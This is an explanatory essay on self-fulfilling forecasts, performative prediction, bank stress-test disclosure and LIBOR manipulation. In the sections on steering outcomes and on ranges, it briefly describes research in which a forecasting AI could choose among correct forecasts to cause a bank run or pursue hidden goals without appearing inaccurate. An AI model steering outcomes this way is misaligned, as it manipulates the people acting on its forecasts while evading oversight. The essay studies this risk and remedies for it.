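In Krugman's model of a doomed currency peg, a forecast of the attack date can stay correct after everyone has read it. Forecasts like this exist in many other settings. Two articles from 1954 showed that, under fairly mild conditions, at least one forecast remains correct after publication. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani, covered markets, and an article by Herbert Simon covered election polls that change how people vote. Both challenged the economist Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 argument that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because people who read them might act in ways that made them wrong.

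### Why a correct forecast exists

The argument uses a reaction function R, the rule that gives the outcome R(P) when a forecaster announces P. A correct public forecast is a fixed point, a number for which

R(P) = P

Suppose the forecast P is a share or a probability, so that both it and the outcome R(P) lie between 0 and 1. Suppose also that R is continuous, meaning that the outcome never jumps when the forecast changes slightly. The difference R(P) − P is zero or more when the forecaster announces 0 and zero or less when the forecaster announces 1, so it must equal zero for some forecast, and that forecast is correct. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this reasoning to several quantities at once, such as the prices of many goods.

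For example, suppose a bank has a 60% chance of failing if nobody expects trouble, but a more alarming forecast persuades its owners to put in more capital:

R(P) = 0.6 − 0.4P

If a supervisor ignores the reaction and announces a 0.6 chance of failure, the chance drops to 0.36. A supervisor can allow for the reaction by solving P = 0.6 − 0.4P and announcing 0.43, which is then the actual chance of failure. This warning is correct even though it is self-defeating, since it makes failure less likely.

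A reaction that jumps can have fixed points too. If 10% of depositors withdraw when the forecast is that fewer than 40% will, and 90% withdraw otherwise, then 10% and 90% are both correct forecasts, as in a bank run.

The jump can also go the other way. Suppose the central bank makes an emergency loan whenever the published forecast reaches 40%, and the loan calms depositors. If the forecast is below 40%, there is no loan and 90% of depositors withdraw. If it is 40% or higher, the central bank makes the loan and only 10% withdraw. So no forecast is correct, even if the forecaster understands the situation perfectly.

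### Objections to the proof

Critics of Simon's proof objected to its use of continuous quantities, since voters and depositors come in whole numbers. Suppose five of a bank's ten depositors withdraw if the forecast is four or fewer, and four withdraw if it is five or more. No whole-number forecast is correct, but forecasts of four and five each miss by only one person, and an error of one would hardly matter in a crowd of a million. The objection is serious only when many people change their behaviour at the same number, as they do in the example of the loan. The critics also doubted that mathematics alone could establish what is possible in society, and pointed out that published election forecasts sometimes come true.

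Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. He found that unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved. Proving that a correct prediction exists in a simple market therefore doesn't guarantee that one exists in a complicated market.

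Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster needs to know the reaction function R to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, stresses that R depends on how far people believe the forecast, so each level of belief has its own correct forecast. If the bank's owners respond only half as strongly as the supervisor assumes, the reaction is 0.6 − 0.2P and the correct forecast is 0.50. A supervisor who announces 0.43 will then see a failure rate of 0.51 among banks like this one.

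### Followers and opponents of the crowd

Palacio-Vera argues that forecasters can sometimes manage without this knowledge. His model contains "trackers", who do what they expect most others to do, like depositors in a run, and "hermits", who do the opposite, like drivers avoiding a crowded road. After each round, people compare what they expected with what happened:

new expectation = old expectation + α × (actual share − old expectation)

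Here α is the fraction of the error that people correct each day. Each person has a threshold, the expected share at which they change their mind. In a simple version, the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a fraction h of the crowd are hermits and everyone expects a share Z to act, then the share who do act is h(1 − Z) + (1 − h)Z. The table starts with an expectation of 30% and assumes that people correct the whole error each day (α = 1).

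| Hermits in the crowd | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| 75% | 60% | 45% | 53% | 49% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 40% | 45% | 48% | 49% |
| None | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The mixed crowds all approach 50%, wherever they start, so a forecast of 50% eventually comes true even if many people doubt it. A crowd made up only of hermits swings back and forth forever, unless people correct only part of their error, in which case it also settles at 50%.

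In a crowd of trackers, by contrast, any forecast comes true if everyone believes it, because expectations alone determine the outcome. If only some people believe it, it may not come true. Palacio-Vera gives the example of a forecaster who announces 7/8 but knows the result will be 7/16, so the public forecast is false even though the private one is correct.

Both results are of limited use for warnings of collapse. The claim about trackers holds only if thresholds vary widely from person to person. In the bank with 100 depositors, everyone had the same threshold of 40 withdrawals, so a prediction of 50 made all 100 withdraw. Palacio-Vera acknowledges that his model leaves out such effects. The claim about hermits holds only if people can learn from their mistakes over several rounds, and a bank run or a devaluation usually allows only one. If people can't learn this way and the forecaster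 doesn't know their expectations, the forecaster in his model cannot make a correct public prediction for a crowd with many hermits.

### Learning the reaction by retraining

Economists took up Grunberg and Modigliani's idea in the theory of rational expectations, in which people's forecasts already allow for the effects of those forecasts. Machine learning researchers largely ignored it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* that the standard theory assumed a model's predictions do not change the data.

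Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, dropped this assumption. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. A model is performatively stable if no other available model has a lower average error on the data that appear after its release. Retraining it on those data gives back the same model, so stability is the counterpart of a fixed point. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest average error when each model is tested on the data its own release would produce. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that stability is much easier to check, because an analyst needs only the data from the current model. To check optimality, the analyst would also need to know what data every other model would have produced.

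Organisations often cope with changing data by retraining again and again. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the model. γ measures how sharply the error curves upwards around its lowest point, and β is an upper limit on how fast the slope of the error can change. For a single forecast with squared error, γ and β are equal, so the outcome must move by less than one point for each point of change in the forecast.

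The supervisor in the first example meets this condition, since the chance of failure moves by only 0.4 points for each point the forecast moves. If the supervisor announces 0.6, the failure rate is 0.36. If the supervisor then announces 0.36 for the next group of similar banks, the rate is 0.456, and announcing each new rate in turn gives 0.418 and then 0.433. Each error is 40% of the one before, so the forecasts soon settle at about 0.43. If the chance of failure were 1 − P, the forecasts would alternate between 0.6 and 0.4 forever.

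*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) extends the convergence result to some models whose error curve is not bowl-shaped, by changing the assumption about the reaction. Jumps in the reaction are harder to handle, and they are common. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that they arise whenever people base a decision on whether a prediction has crossed a threshold, as the central bank does in the loan example.

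*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster can be accurate on average by choosing at random between forecasts, even when the response to a forecast jumps. In the loan example, the forecaster could announce just under 40% three times in eight and exactly 40% the other five times. On average, 40% of depositors then withdraw (3/8 × 90% + 5/8 × 10%), so the forecasts look accurate to anyone who treats 39.9% and 40% as the same number. But the actual share is always 90% or 10%, so every individual forecast is badly wrong and would not help a depositor much.

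Neither retraining nor Perdomo's method requires the forecaster to know R beforehand, because both learn from the results of earlier forecasts. This answers the objection about knowledge well for a lender that makes thousands of predictions a year. In Perdomo's method, halving the error takes about four times as many forecasts. Banking crises are too rare to provide that many, and banks and depositors would probably change in the meantime.

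### Why scoring rules don't reward correct forecasts

If the forecaster knows R, whether they publish a fixed point depends on their incentives. A common scoring rule sets a penalty of (1 − P)² if the event happens and P² if it doesn't. If the event has a fixed probability q, the average penalty is (P − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when P = q. This makes the rule proper, meaning that a forecaster can do no better than report the probability they believe.

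When the forecast influences the event, q becomes R(P):

average penalty = (P − R(P))² + R(P) × (1 − R(P))

The first term measures the forecast's inaccuracy and is zero at a fixed point. The second measures the event's uncertainty and is largest when the probability is 50%, so a forecaster can reduce it by pushing the event towards certainty. Suppose a bank's chance of failure is R(P) = 0.1 + 0.8P.

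| Announced chance of failure | Actual chance | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 25% | 30% | 0.21 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 70% | 0.21 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The only correct forecast, 50%, gets the worst score. A forecaster who cares only about the score will announce 0% or 100% and has no reason to prefer the one that probably saves the bank. Retraining would settle at 50%, because 0.8 is below 1, so a stable forecast can also have the largest error. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that this can happen even with only one stable model. However, Perdomo and colleagues showed that stable and optimal models lie close together when the reaction is weak.

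Changing the scoring rule doesn't fully solve the problem. In ordinary forecasting, only an honest report maximises the expected score under a strictly proper rule. But Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that every such rule will sometimes give another forecast a higher score than the only fixed point. The distortion may be small. With the reaction 0.6 − 0.4P, the best-scoring forecast is 44% and the actual chance is 42%. But in 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was an average distance of 0.10 from the actual probabilities, enough to matter in many decisions.

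For events with only two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that make the error arbitrarily small if there is a known limit on how strongly people react. But the rewards have to vary enormously. An expert might gain millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two-thirds and only a few cents near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every reaction of a given strength.

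### Power over which forecast comes true

A forecaster who faces several fixed points can also influence the outcome by choosing among them. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct if published. The newspaper can therefore make a run unlikely or very likely, and nobody could show from its record that it had been inaccurate. Under the squared-error rule, 10% and 90% carry the same average penalty of 0.09, while 60% carries 0.24. A small outside interest, such as a bet against the bank's shares, would be enough to determine which of the first two the newspaper chose.

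Oesterheld and colleagues suggest training a forecaster without rewarding it for steering the outcome. At each step, the trainer holds the outcome probabilities fixed, adjusts the forecast to match them, and only then lets people react. Under suitable conditions, this leads to a fixed point, but which one depends on the starting forecast. In the newspaper example, a forecast that starts at 55% drifts down to 10%, while one that starts at 65% drifts up to 90%. An arbitrary first guess may therefore still cause a run, even though the training doesn't reward the system for causing one. A prediction market, where people bet on the outcome, also gets close to a fixed point if each trader is too small to move the price much.

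### Forecasts for each possible response

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, propose avoiding the problem by forecasting what will happen under each possible response. In the example of the emergency loan, no single forecast was correct. But the forecaster can announce that 90% of depositors will withdraw without the loan and 10% with it. The central bank then lends, and 10% withdraw, as forecast. Climate scientists already publish temperature forecasts for different levels of emissions, and epidemiologists publish similar scenarios.

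A conditional forecast works if it affects the outcome only through the response named in its condition. If depositors read "90% without a loan" and withdraw before the central bank has acted, the forecast affects the outcome by a second route and may be wrong. Boeken and colleagues proved that when a forecaster knows only which things influence which, and not how strongly, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist if and only if every other route is closed off. This condition is hard to meet when a bank's depositors read the same report as the central bank.

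Ordinary scoring rules can still reward lies. Suppose a bank has a 50% chance of failing with a loan and a 95% chance without one, and the central bank chooses whichever option has the lower forecast. An honest forecaster gets the loan approved and expects a penalty of 0.25. A dishonest one claims that failure is certain with the loan and 95% likely without it. The central bank then refuses the loan, which leaves the false claim untested and lowers the forecaster's expected penalty to less than 0.05.

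Boeken and colleagues offer two remedies. The first is to base the forecaster's reward mainly on how well things turn out for the decision maker, with a smaller reward for accuracy. This would remove the motive for the lie about the loan, but it requires agreement on what counts as a good result. The second is to penalise only the gap between the forecast and the actual probability, leaving out the scoring rule's term for uncertainty. To estimate that gap, the scorer needs more than one result. If two similar banks receive the same forecast P and their results, y₁ and y₂ (1 for failure, 0 for survival), are independent, then (P − y₁)(P − y₂) equals the squared gap on average. But during a crisis, one bank's failure makes others more likely, so independent results would be hard to find.

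### Ranges instead of single numbers

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) addresses the forecaster's power to choose among several correct answers. An AI system that only answers questions could still use this power to pursue hidden goals. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and investors will read the answer too. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each be correct if announced. Heitzig proposes that the system report a set of probabilities by a rule fixed in advance, instead of picking one.

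It isn't enough to require that the resulting probability lie somewhere in the set. The range from 0% to 100% always passes that test, and so does each of the three correct numbers alone. Heitzig therefore requires that the set still be right if a reader narrows it down and acts on only part of it. Let f(C′) be the probability of success when people act on the set C′. The answer C must satisfy

C = {f(C′) : C′ is part of C}

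C contains exactly the probabilities that some reading of C would bring about. The empty set counts as a part of C, so C always includes the probability that would result if the system gave no answer. Several sets may meet this condition, but the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees a smallest one, contained in all the others, and the system reports that set. The theorem does not require the reaction to be continuous, so the method gives an answer even where no single number would be correct.

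If the answer has to be an interval, the result is often simple. Suppose the startup would have a 40% chance of success with no forecast. Announcing 40% would discourage people and lower the chance, announcing that lower number would lower it again, and so on down to 10%. The system then reports 10% to 40%. This holds if a higher forecast never lowers the chance of success, the reaction has no jumps, and announcing a range never produces a result outside those its individual numbers would produce. Another version of the rule includes all the correct single forecasts and gives 10% to 90%.

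This helps if the main worry is a forecaster with hidden aims. But a range of 10% to 90% gives a bank supervisor almost no information, and the narrower answer depends heavily on the starting point. With a starting chance of 79%, the interval runs down to 10%, while with 81% it runs up to 90%. Someone also has to choose between the two versions of the rule. The calculation requires an estimate of how people would react to many different answers, although they see only one, and Heitzig lists this as an open question.

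### Accurate warnings and useful ones

A forecast can be correct without doing any good. In the example where 10% and 90% are both correct, a supervisor who announces 90% will see 90% of depositors withdraw. The warning will be accurate, but it will have caused the disaster it predicted. In an everyday case described by Perdomo and colleagues, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

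A useful warning may also look inaccurate. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe American school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate so that schools can help them. If the help works, many of those pupils graduate, and the predictions seem too pessimistic. Retraining the model only to match the results might then lower its risk estimates and direct help away from pupils who still need it.

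A false forecast can do more good than a correct one. With the reaction 0.6 − 0.4P, the correct forecast leaves the bank with a 43% chance of failure, but a supervisor who falsely announces certain failure would cut it to 20%. If people notice the exaggeration and respond only a third as strongly the next time, however, the same announcement leaves the chance at 47%, which is higher than the 43% a correct forecast would have achieved with their full trust.

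## Should supervisors publish or withhold signs of bank weakness?

Bank supervisors see loan files and trading records that depositors never see, so they often know first that a bank is weak. American examiners give every bank a CAMELS rating, from 1 for the best to 5 for the worst, and keep it secret. Since 2009 the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, has also run stress tests, which estimate how much capital large banks would lose in an imaginary recession. In the 2013 test, unemployment rose to 12% and share prices fell by more than half. Unlike CAMELS ratings, the stress test results for each bank are now public.

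### The case for publishing

If investors know that a bank is taking large risks, they charge it more for funds, and managers who expect this take fewer risks. Goldstein and Sapra (2013), in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed*, give the example of American savings and loan associations, which had made long fixed-rate mortgages before interest rates rose. A loan that pays 6 a year forever is worth 100 when the market rate is 6%, but only 50 when the rate is 12%. The associations' accounts still valued such loans at 100, so their losses emerged slowly. Reporting market values would arguably have exposed the problem sooner and made it cheaper to fix.

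Publication can also protect sound banks. If investors know that three banks out of ten are insolvent but not which three, they may refuse to lend to any of them. *Should bank stress test results be public* (Hennessey, 2009), written in April 2009 as the first American stress test results were due, argued that publication could cause a panic but that better-informed markets were much more likely to respond calmly. The consultancy FedFin added that secrecy would fail anyway, because traders would see which banks were looking for capital.

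Finally, a supervisor who keeps a bad result secret can put off acting on it. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, and the public knew of none of them. Publishing them might have forced the bank to act in 2022, but it might also have started the run a year early.

### The case for withholding

A published test result is a public signal, and creditors may give it too much weight. Goldstein and Sapra explain this with a 2002 model by Morris and Shin, in which each creditor wants to respond correctly to the bank's condition but also to do what other creditors do. Let r, between 0 and 1, be the importance of matching the others. Then

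weight on the public estimate = α / (α + β(1 − r))

where α is the precision of the public estimate and β that of the creditor's own. If the two are equally precise, the public estimate deserves a weight of one-half, and it gets that when r is 0. When r is 0.8, it gets 0.83. An error in the published figure therefore does more damage than an equally large error in private research.

Lenders in Argentina behaved the same way. In 1998 the country's public credit registry announced that it would start sharing lenders' assessments of about 540,000 people and firms with debts below $200,000. After the announcement, lenders cut credit to borrowers they already had bad news about, although all they had learned was that other lenders would soon have the same news.

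Publication can also distort what banks do before the test. Suppose one loan portfolio earns 5 this year and 5 next year, while another earns 2 and then 10. The second is better, but if investors see only this year's earnings and cannot tell which portfolio the bank holds, a manager who cares about the share price will choose the first. Goldstein and Sapra cite a laboratory experiment in which experienced financial managers became more short-sighted when they had to report more often under pressure from investors. Routine examinations depend on bankers talking openly to examiners, and *The costs and benefits of bank supervisory disclosure* warns that releasing the results could make information harder to collect.

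The remaining objection to publishing is that it can stop banks from insuring each other, even if creditors never panic and managers never cheat. Suppose two banks each have an even chance of needing cash next month, and they could agree now that whichever is luckier will lend to the other. If a published test reveals which bank will need the cash before they sign, the other has no reason to go ahead. Economists call this loss of insurance the Hirshleifer effect, after Jack Hirshleifer, who described it in 1971.

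### Grouping weak banks with strong ones

A supervisor can avoid some of this loss by publishing less than it knows. Goldstein and Leitner (2018), in *Stress tests and information disclosure*, worked out how much to reveal. In a simplified version of their model, a random shock will raise or lower the value of each bank's assets by 30, with equal probability. A bank whose assets end up worth less than 100 loses another 20, perhaps because its creditors run. Investors will take on the risk of the shock by buying a bank's assets at their average value given what is public. At first, only the supervisor knows what each bank's assets are worth before the shock.

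In good times, bank A's assets are worth 120 and bank B's are worth 90. If the supervisor withholds these values, investors pay the average, 105, for either bank's assets, and both banks are safe. If the supervisor publishes them, investors pay only 90 for B's assets. B then does better to keep its assets and hope for a good shock, which leaves it with an even chance of losing 20.

In bad times, A is worth 120, B 80 and C 70.

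| What the supervisor announces | What investors pay | Expected extra losses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 for any bank, so none sells | 30 (10 at each bank) |
| Every bank's value | 120 for A, 80 for B, 70 for C, so only A sells | 20 (B and C) |
| "A and B are in the upper group, C is in the lower" | 100 for A or B, 70 for C | 10 (C) |

The grouped announcement works best because A is exactly strong enough for both A and B to sell when they are grouped together. Adding C to the upper group would lower its average to 90, and nobody would sell. Goldstein and Leitner conclude that it can be best to reveal nothing in normal times and part of the results in bad times. Sometimes the best groups do not follow the banks' order of strength.

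The arrangement fails if A knows what it is worth. It would give up 20 by selling for 100 but avoid an expected loss of only 10, so it refuses. Investors then realise that only B wants to sell, so they offer 80. A would accept 110, but an upper group averages that much only if it has three banks like A for every bank like B. Grouping also fails when every bank is below 100, or when journalists and analysts can work out which members are weak. Even when grouping works, the strong bank pays for the weak one, which gives bankers less reason to keep their banks strong.

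Goldstein and Sapra describe another model, by Matthieu Bouvard, Pierre Chaigneau and Adolfo de Motta, that also favours publishing in bad times, but because it can prevent runs. Creditors who know nothing about individual banks run on all of them when the system looks weak and on none when it looks strong. Publishing bank-level results therefore prevents some runs in bad times and causes some in good times. But if the supervisor also knows more than creditors about the whole system, they take its decision to publish as a sign that the system is weak, so it may withhold results when it should publish them.

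### Rescue money and the tests of 2009 to 2011

Miguel Faria-e-Castro, Joseba Martinez and Thomas Philippon argue in *Runs versus Lemons* (2017) that the right amount of disclosure depends on how much a government can spend. Secrecy makes it hard for good banks to raise money, because investors fear buying into a bad one (a "lemon"). Disclosure solves that problem but exposes bad banks to runs.

Suppose that publishing results would save each of seven sound banks 3 in funding costs but cause runs at three weak banks, each costing 10. If the government cannot prevent the runs, publishing would save 21 and cost 30, so it should withhold the results. If it can prevent each run at a cost of 2, publishing would save 21 and cost 6, so it should publish. In their model, a government with plenty of money may even spend less than a poorer one, because better information lets sound banks raise funds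 without its help.

The first American and European tests fit this argument fairly well.

| Test | Banks tested | Banks that fell short | Total shortfall | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, May 2009 | 19 | 10 | $75 billion | Nine of the ten filled the gap by November without new government money |
| Europe, July 2010 | 91 | 7 | €3.5 billion | Ireland's two largest banks passed, but in November Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks |
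| Europe, July 2011 | 90 | 8 | €2.5 billion | The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed, then needed a state rescue in October |

In 2009 the American Treasury promised capital to any tested bank that could not raise it privately. Europe had no common fund for banks, so each government had to rescue its own. The tests also differed in severity. The 2010 European test applied losses only to government bonds that banks held for trading, which excluded most of the government bonds they owned. Goldstein and Sapra attribute much of the American success to supervisors announcing in advance what a bank had to do to pass and what would happen if it failed.

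Share prices suggest that the American results contained new information. Stavros Peristiani, Donald Morgan and Vanessa Savino found in 2010 that investors had largely guessed which banks would fall short, as FedFin had expected, but not by how much. Banks with larger shortfalls than expected lost value relative to the market. Bertrand Candelon and Amadou Sy compared tests from 2009 to 2013 and found a large positive reaction for the tested banks in 2009 but a clearly negative one to the European results of 2011. Markets were already falling that summer because of the euro area's debt crisis, so some of that reaction may have been unrelated to the test.

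None of the three publications set off an immediate run on a bank that had failed its test. This counts against the worst fears about naming banks, but the European tests are weak evidence because they named very few banks, and those had small capital shortfalls.

Goldstein and Sapra would prefer supervisors to publish totals for the whole system, which let banks keep sharing risk and give each one little reason to make its accounts look better than they are. They would want any results for individual banks to come with each bank's exposures and a statement of how supervisors will deal with the weak ones. In June 2020 the Federal Reserve published only totals for its extra pandemic scenarios. Schoenholtz and Cecchetti, in *If the Fed Puts its Stress Test Results in the Shadows*, warned that anything short of full transparency risked instability. No run on a large American bank followed, but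 the government was supporting the economy on an enormous scale at the time.

### When supervisors rely on market prices

Supervisors also read warning indicators that other people produce, such as share prices. Traders risk their own money, and a bank's share price can fall months before its next examination. In November 2008, after Citigroup's shares had collapsed, the US government guaranteed up to $306 billion of the bank's assets and promised it another $20 billion. Goldstein and Sapra cite this as a case in which prices influenced a rescue.

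Philip Bond, Itay Goldstein and Edward Prescott showed in *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (2010) that using prices this way can make them less informative. Suppose a supervisor wants to help any bank whose shares would otherwise be worth less than 50. Help adds 20 to the value of the shares, and traders know that a particular bank's shares are worth 40 without it. If the supervisor acts whenever the price is below 50, any price below 50 brings a rescue that makes the shares worth 60, so nobody will sell at that price. At 50 or above, no rescue comes and the shares are worth only 40, so nobody will buy. No price is consistent with the rule, just as no forecast was correct in the example of the central bank's emergency loan.

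Now suppose traders expect the supervisor to find out about the bank's weakness in some other way and rescue it. Its shares then trade at 60, the same price as those of a healthy bank worth 60 that will get no help. Because the price already includes the expected rescue, it no longer reveals the need for one. To tell the two banks apart, a supervisor needs more than the price, such as its own estimates accurate to within less than 10. Market prices therefore add to a good examination but can't replace it.

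Publishing the supervisor's own findings can also make prices less informative. In a later model by Bond and Goldstein, traders who expect the government to announce what they are researching have less to gain from the research, so prices reflect less of it. Announcements about matters that traders cannot research, such as the government's policy aims, make prices more informative by reducing the risk of trading. This is another reason to publish system-wide totals, about which traders are unlikely to know more than the supervisor.

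### Should banks see the test in advance?

In recent years the American dispute has shifted from publishing stress test results to publishing the models behind them. Goldstein and Sapra had advised supervisors to keep the full models secret so that banks could not tailor their behavior to the test. In December 2024 the Federal Reserve announced that it would open the models to public comment, and banking groups sued it the same month for more transparency. The Federal Reserve set out its plan in *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025). It published the equations and coefficients of the test's 21 models, and proposed to seek comments every year on the recession scenarios and on any important change to the models.

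Banks care about these details because the test helps to set how much capital they must hold:

stress capital buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest ratio in the test + planned dividends

If a bank's capital starts at 12% of risk-weighted assets and falls to 9%, and it plans dividends of 0.5% of those assets, it needs a buffer of 3.5% on top of its other requirements.

The Federal Reserve expects disclosure to make the test fairer, let outsiders find mistakes, and help banks plan and investors judge risk. The point about planning has theoretical support in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2017), where secrecy prevents gaming but can also discourage useful lending. A bank that does not know whether the supervisor's model assumes losses of 4% or 8% on small-business loans may avoid making them for fear of failing the test. The supervisor could make the test easier instead,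 but Leitner and Williams find that some disclosure may still be better, for instance if capital shortfalls are not very costly.

Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who was in charge of supervision until February 2025, opposed the plan. Barr (2025) predicts in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* that banks will move into assets whose risks the models underestimate. Suppose the model assumes a 4% loss on office loans that would really lose 8%, and correctly assumes 6% on other loans. A bank that moves 100 from other loans into office loans lowers its projected loss by 2 and raises its true loss by 2, so its test result improves as it becomes weaker. If many banks do this, they will all hold the same underestimated risk. Dogra and Rhee (2017) similarly argue that banks choose the portfolios that regulators consider safe, which makes the system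 less diversified.

Barr also expects comments to push requirements down, since banks will object to whatever raises them and ignore errors in their favour. He calculated that the proposed models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or $115 billion. The Federal Reserve expected changes to its revenue model to offset most of this increase, but Barr doubted the offset would last because the new model relies partly on the banks' own estimates.

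The 2026 stress test showed how seeing the scenarios early could help banks. The Federal Reserve published the proposed scenarios on 24 October 2025 and tested banks' balance sheets as of 31 December, almost ten weeks later. Cook (2026), in *Statement on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, pointed out that banks could use such a gap to rearrange their securities temporarily and reduce their losses in the test. Partly for this reason, she supported keeping the existing capital buffers until 2027, which removed most of the benefit of doing so. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, dissented because those buffers reflected out-of-date risks. The 2025 proposal moves the balance-sheet date to 30 September. If the scenarios are published after that date, banks cannot adjust their balance sheets to the scenarios' details, although they will still know the models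 all year.

In the results that the Federal Reserve (2026) published in June, the 32 banks would lose a total of nearly $708 billion, and their combined capital ratio would fall from 12.8% to 11.2%. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that this was the smallest decline since the Federal Reserve reformed the test in 2020. But Barr had described the proposed scenario as mild by past standards and said that changes to the models had made the test easier. The smaller decline could therefore reflect stronger banks, an easier test, or banks reshuffling their balance sheets before the end of December.

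On 30 September 2026 the Federal Reserve approved the final rules by six votes to one (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Barr cast the only vote against. 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes rules very close to the proposals. The Federal Reserve will ask for comments on scenarios and important model changes every year, and from 2028 it will base each bank's buffer on the average of its last two results. It expects requirements to vary about half as much from year to year, with no material change in their overall level.

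Averaging alone could produce that reduction. The change in a two-year average is half the difference between this year's result and the result from two years ago, so if results in different years are independent, averaging halves the typical change. It also delays the warning. If a bank's result worsens from 3% to 5%, its buffer rises only to 4% in the first year.

Under the final rules, banks with large trading operations will face two different market shocks each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count. This should make the test harder to game, because a bank that hedges against only one shock gains little. Barr has also proposed separating capital requirements from test results, and Cook wants extra exploratory scenarios that do not directly set requirements. Both ideas follow the logic of Goodhart's law, since banks have less reason to distort a measure when less money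 depends on it.

Barr complained that the 2025 proposal acknowledged gaming would increase but did not estimate by how much. Supervisors could measure some of this gaming by comparing each bank's securities and hedges on the test date with those it held a few weeks before and after. The comparison would reveal temporary changes, but a lasting move into assets whose risk the models underestimate would be much harder to detect.

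## Can interested traders move the indicator itself?

A bank can improve its stress test result by changing what it owns before the test. Some indicators are easier to alter because the people who gain from a particular reading also help produce it. A depositor who withdraws money after seeing a bad figure is only reacting to it, and the figure may have been accurate. But a trader whose contracts pay more when the figure is high has a reason to raise it, even if the banks behind it are sound. Other people may then react to the false figure as they would to a true one.

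### How banks set LIBOR

The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) was an estimate of the interest rate at which large banks could borrow from one another without collateral. It determined payments on contracts worth more than $300 trillion. *Reforming LIBOR and Other Financial Market Benchmarks* (Duffie and Stein, 2015) explains that investors also used the gap between LIBOR and nearly risk-free rates to gauge stress in the banking system. Lenders charge a bank more when they doubt it will repay them, so a wide gap was a warning indicator.

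Every working day, each bank on a panel stated the rate at which it could borrow just before 11 a.m., whether or not it had borrowed anything. The dollar panel had 16 banks. The company that calculated the rate discarded the four highest and four lowest answers and averaged the other eight.

The UK Supreme Court's *R v Hayes; R v Palombo* (2025) recounts a case from November 2005. A manager at Deutsche Bank in New York told the colleague who submitted the bank's dollar rates that his traders would gain from a higher one-month rate. The colleague submitted 4.295% instead of 4.29%. The other seven banks in the middle group had all submitted 4.29%, so the result was

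LIBOR = (7 × 4.29 + 4.295) / 8 = 4.29063%

The traders were due to receive one month's interest on about $15 billion, so the change was worth roughly $8,000 to them. That is a small sum for a bank, but the traders spent nothing to get it and could ask again the next day.

Discarding the extremes gives less protection than it seems to. Suppose 16 banks would honestly submit 4.01%, 4.02% and so on up to 4.16%. The middle eight run from 4.05% to 4.12% and average 4.085%. If the bank at 4.06% submits 4.30% instead, its submission is discarded, but the bank at 4.13% moves into the middle group and the average rises to about 4.094%. One bank's influence is limited, since submitting 43% would have the same effect. If the bank at 4.07% also submits 4.30%, the average rises to about 4.103%. If all 16 banks lower their submissions by 0.20 percentage points, the average falls by the full 0.20.

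### Trading profits and the appearance of health

In June 2012 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, fined Barclays £59.5 million. The FSA's *Final Notice* (2012) records at least 173 requests from traders for particular dollar submissions between January 2005 and May 2009. The FSA compared 111 of these requests with what Barclays then submitted. About 70% of the submissions fitted the request, 14% did not, and the rest were unclear. Some would have fitted by chance, so the emails are better evidence. In March 2006 one submitter told a trader that he was submitting 4.90% although he should have been posting 4.91%. Traders sometimes asked for a rate extreme enough for Barclays to be "kicked out" of the average, which suggests they understood how a discarded submission could still move the average.

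Banks also wanted to look healthy. The U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) fined Barclays $200 million. According to the CFTC's *Release Number 6289-12*, the bank routinely submitted artificially low rates from late August 2007 to early 2009, on instructions from senior management, to protect its reputation.

Banks' desire to look healthy did more harm to LIBOR's value as a warning than traders' pursuit of profit did. Traders wanted a high rate on some days and a low one on others, and they usually asked for changes of one or two hundredths of a percentage point, so much of the distortion would cancel out over several months. A bank that wants to look healthy always submits too low a rate, and it has the most reason to do so when its true borrowing cost is highest.

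Each bank's submitted rate was public. In September 2007, a Bloomberg article asked what was wrong at Barclays, noting that it had submitted the highest three-month rates in three currencies. Barclays believed that its rivals were submitting unrealistically low rates. When other banks understated their rates, an honest bank stood out more, which gave it a stronger incentive to understate its own.

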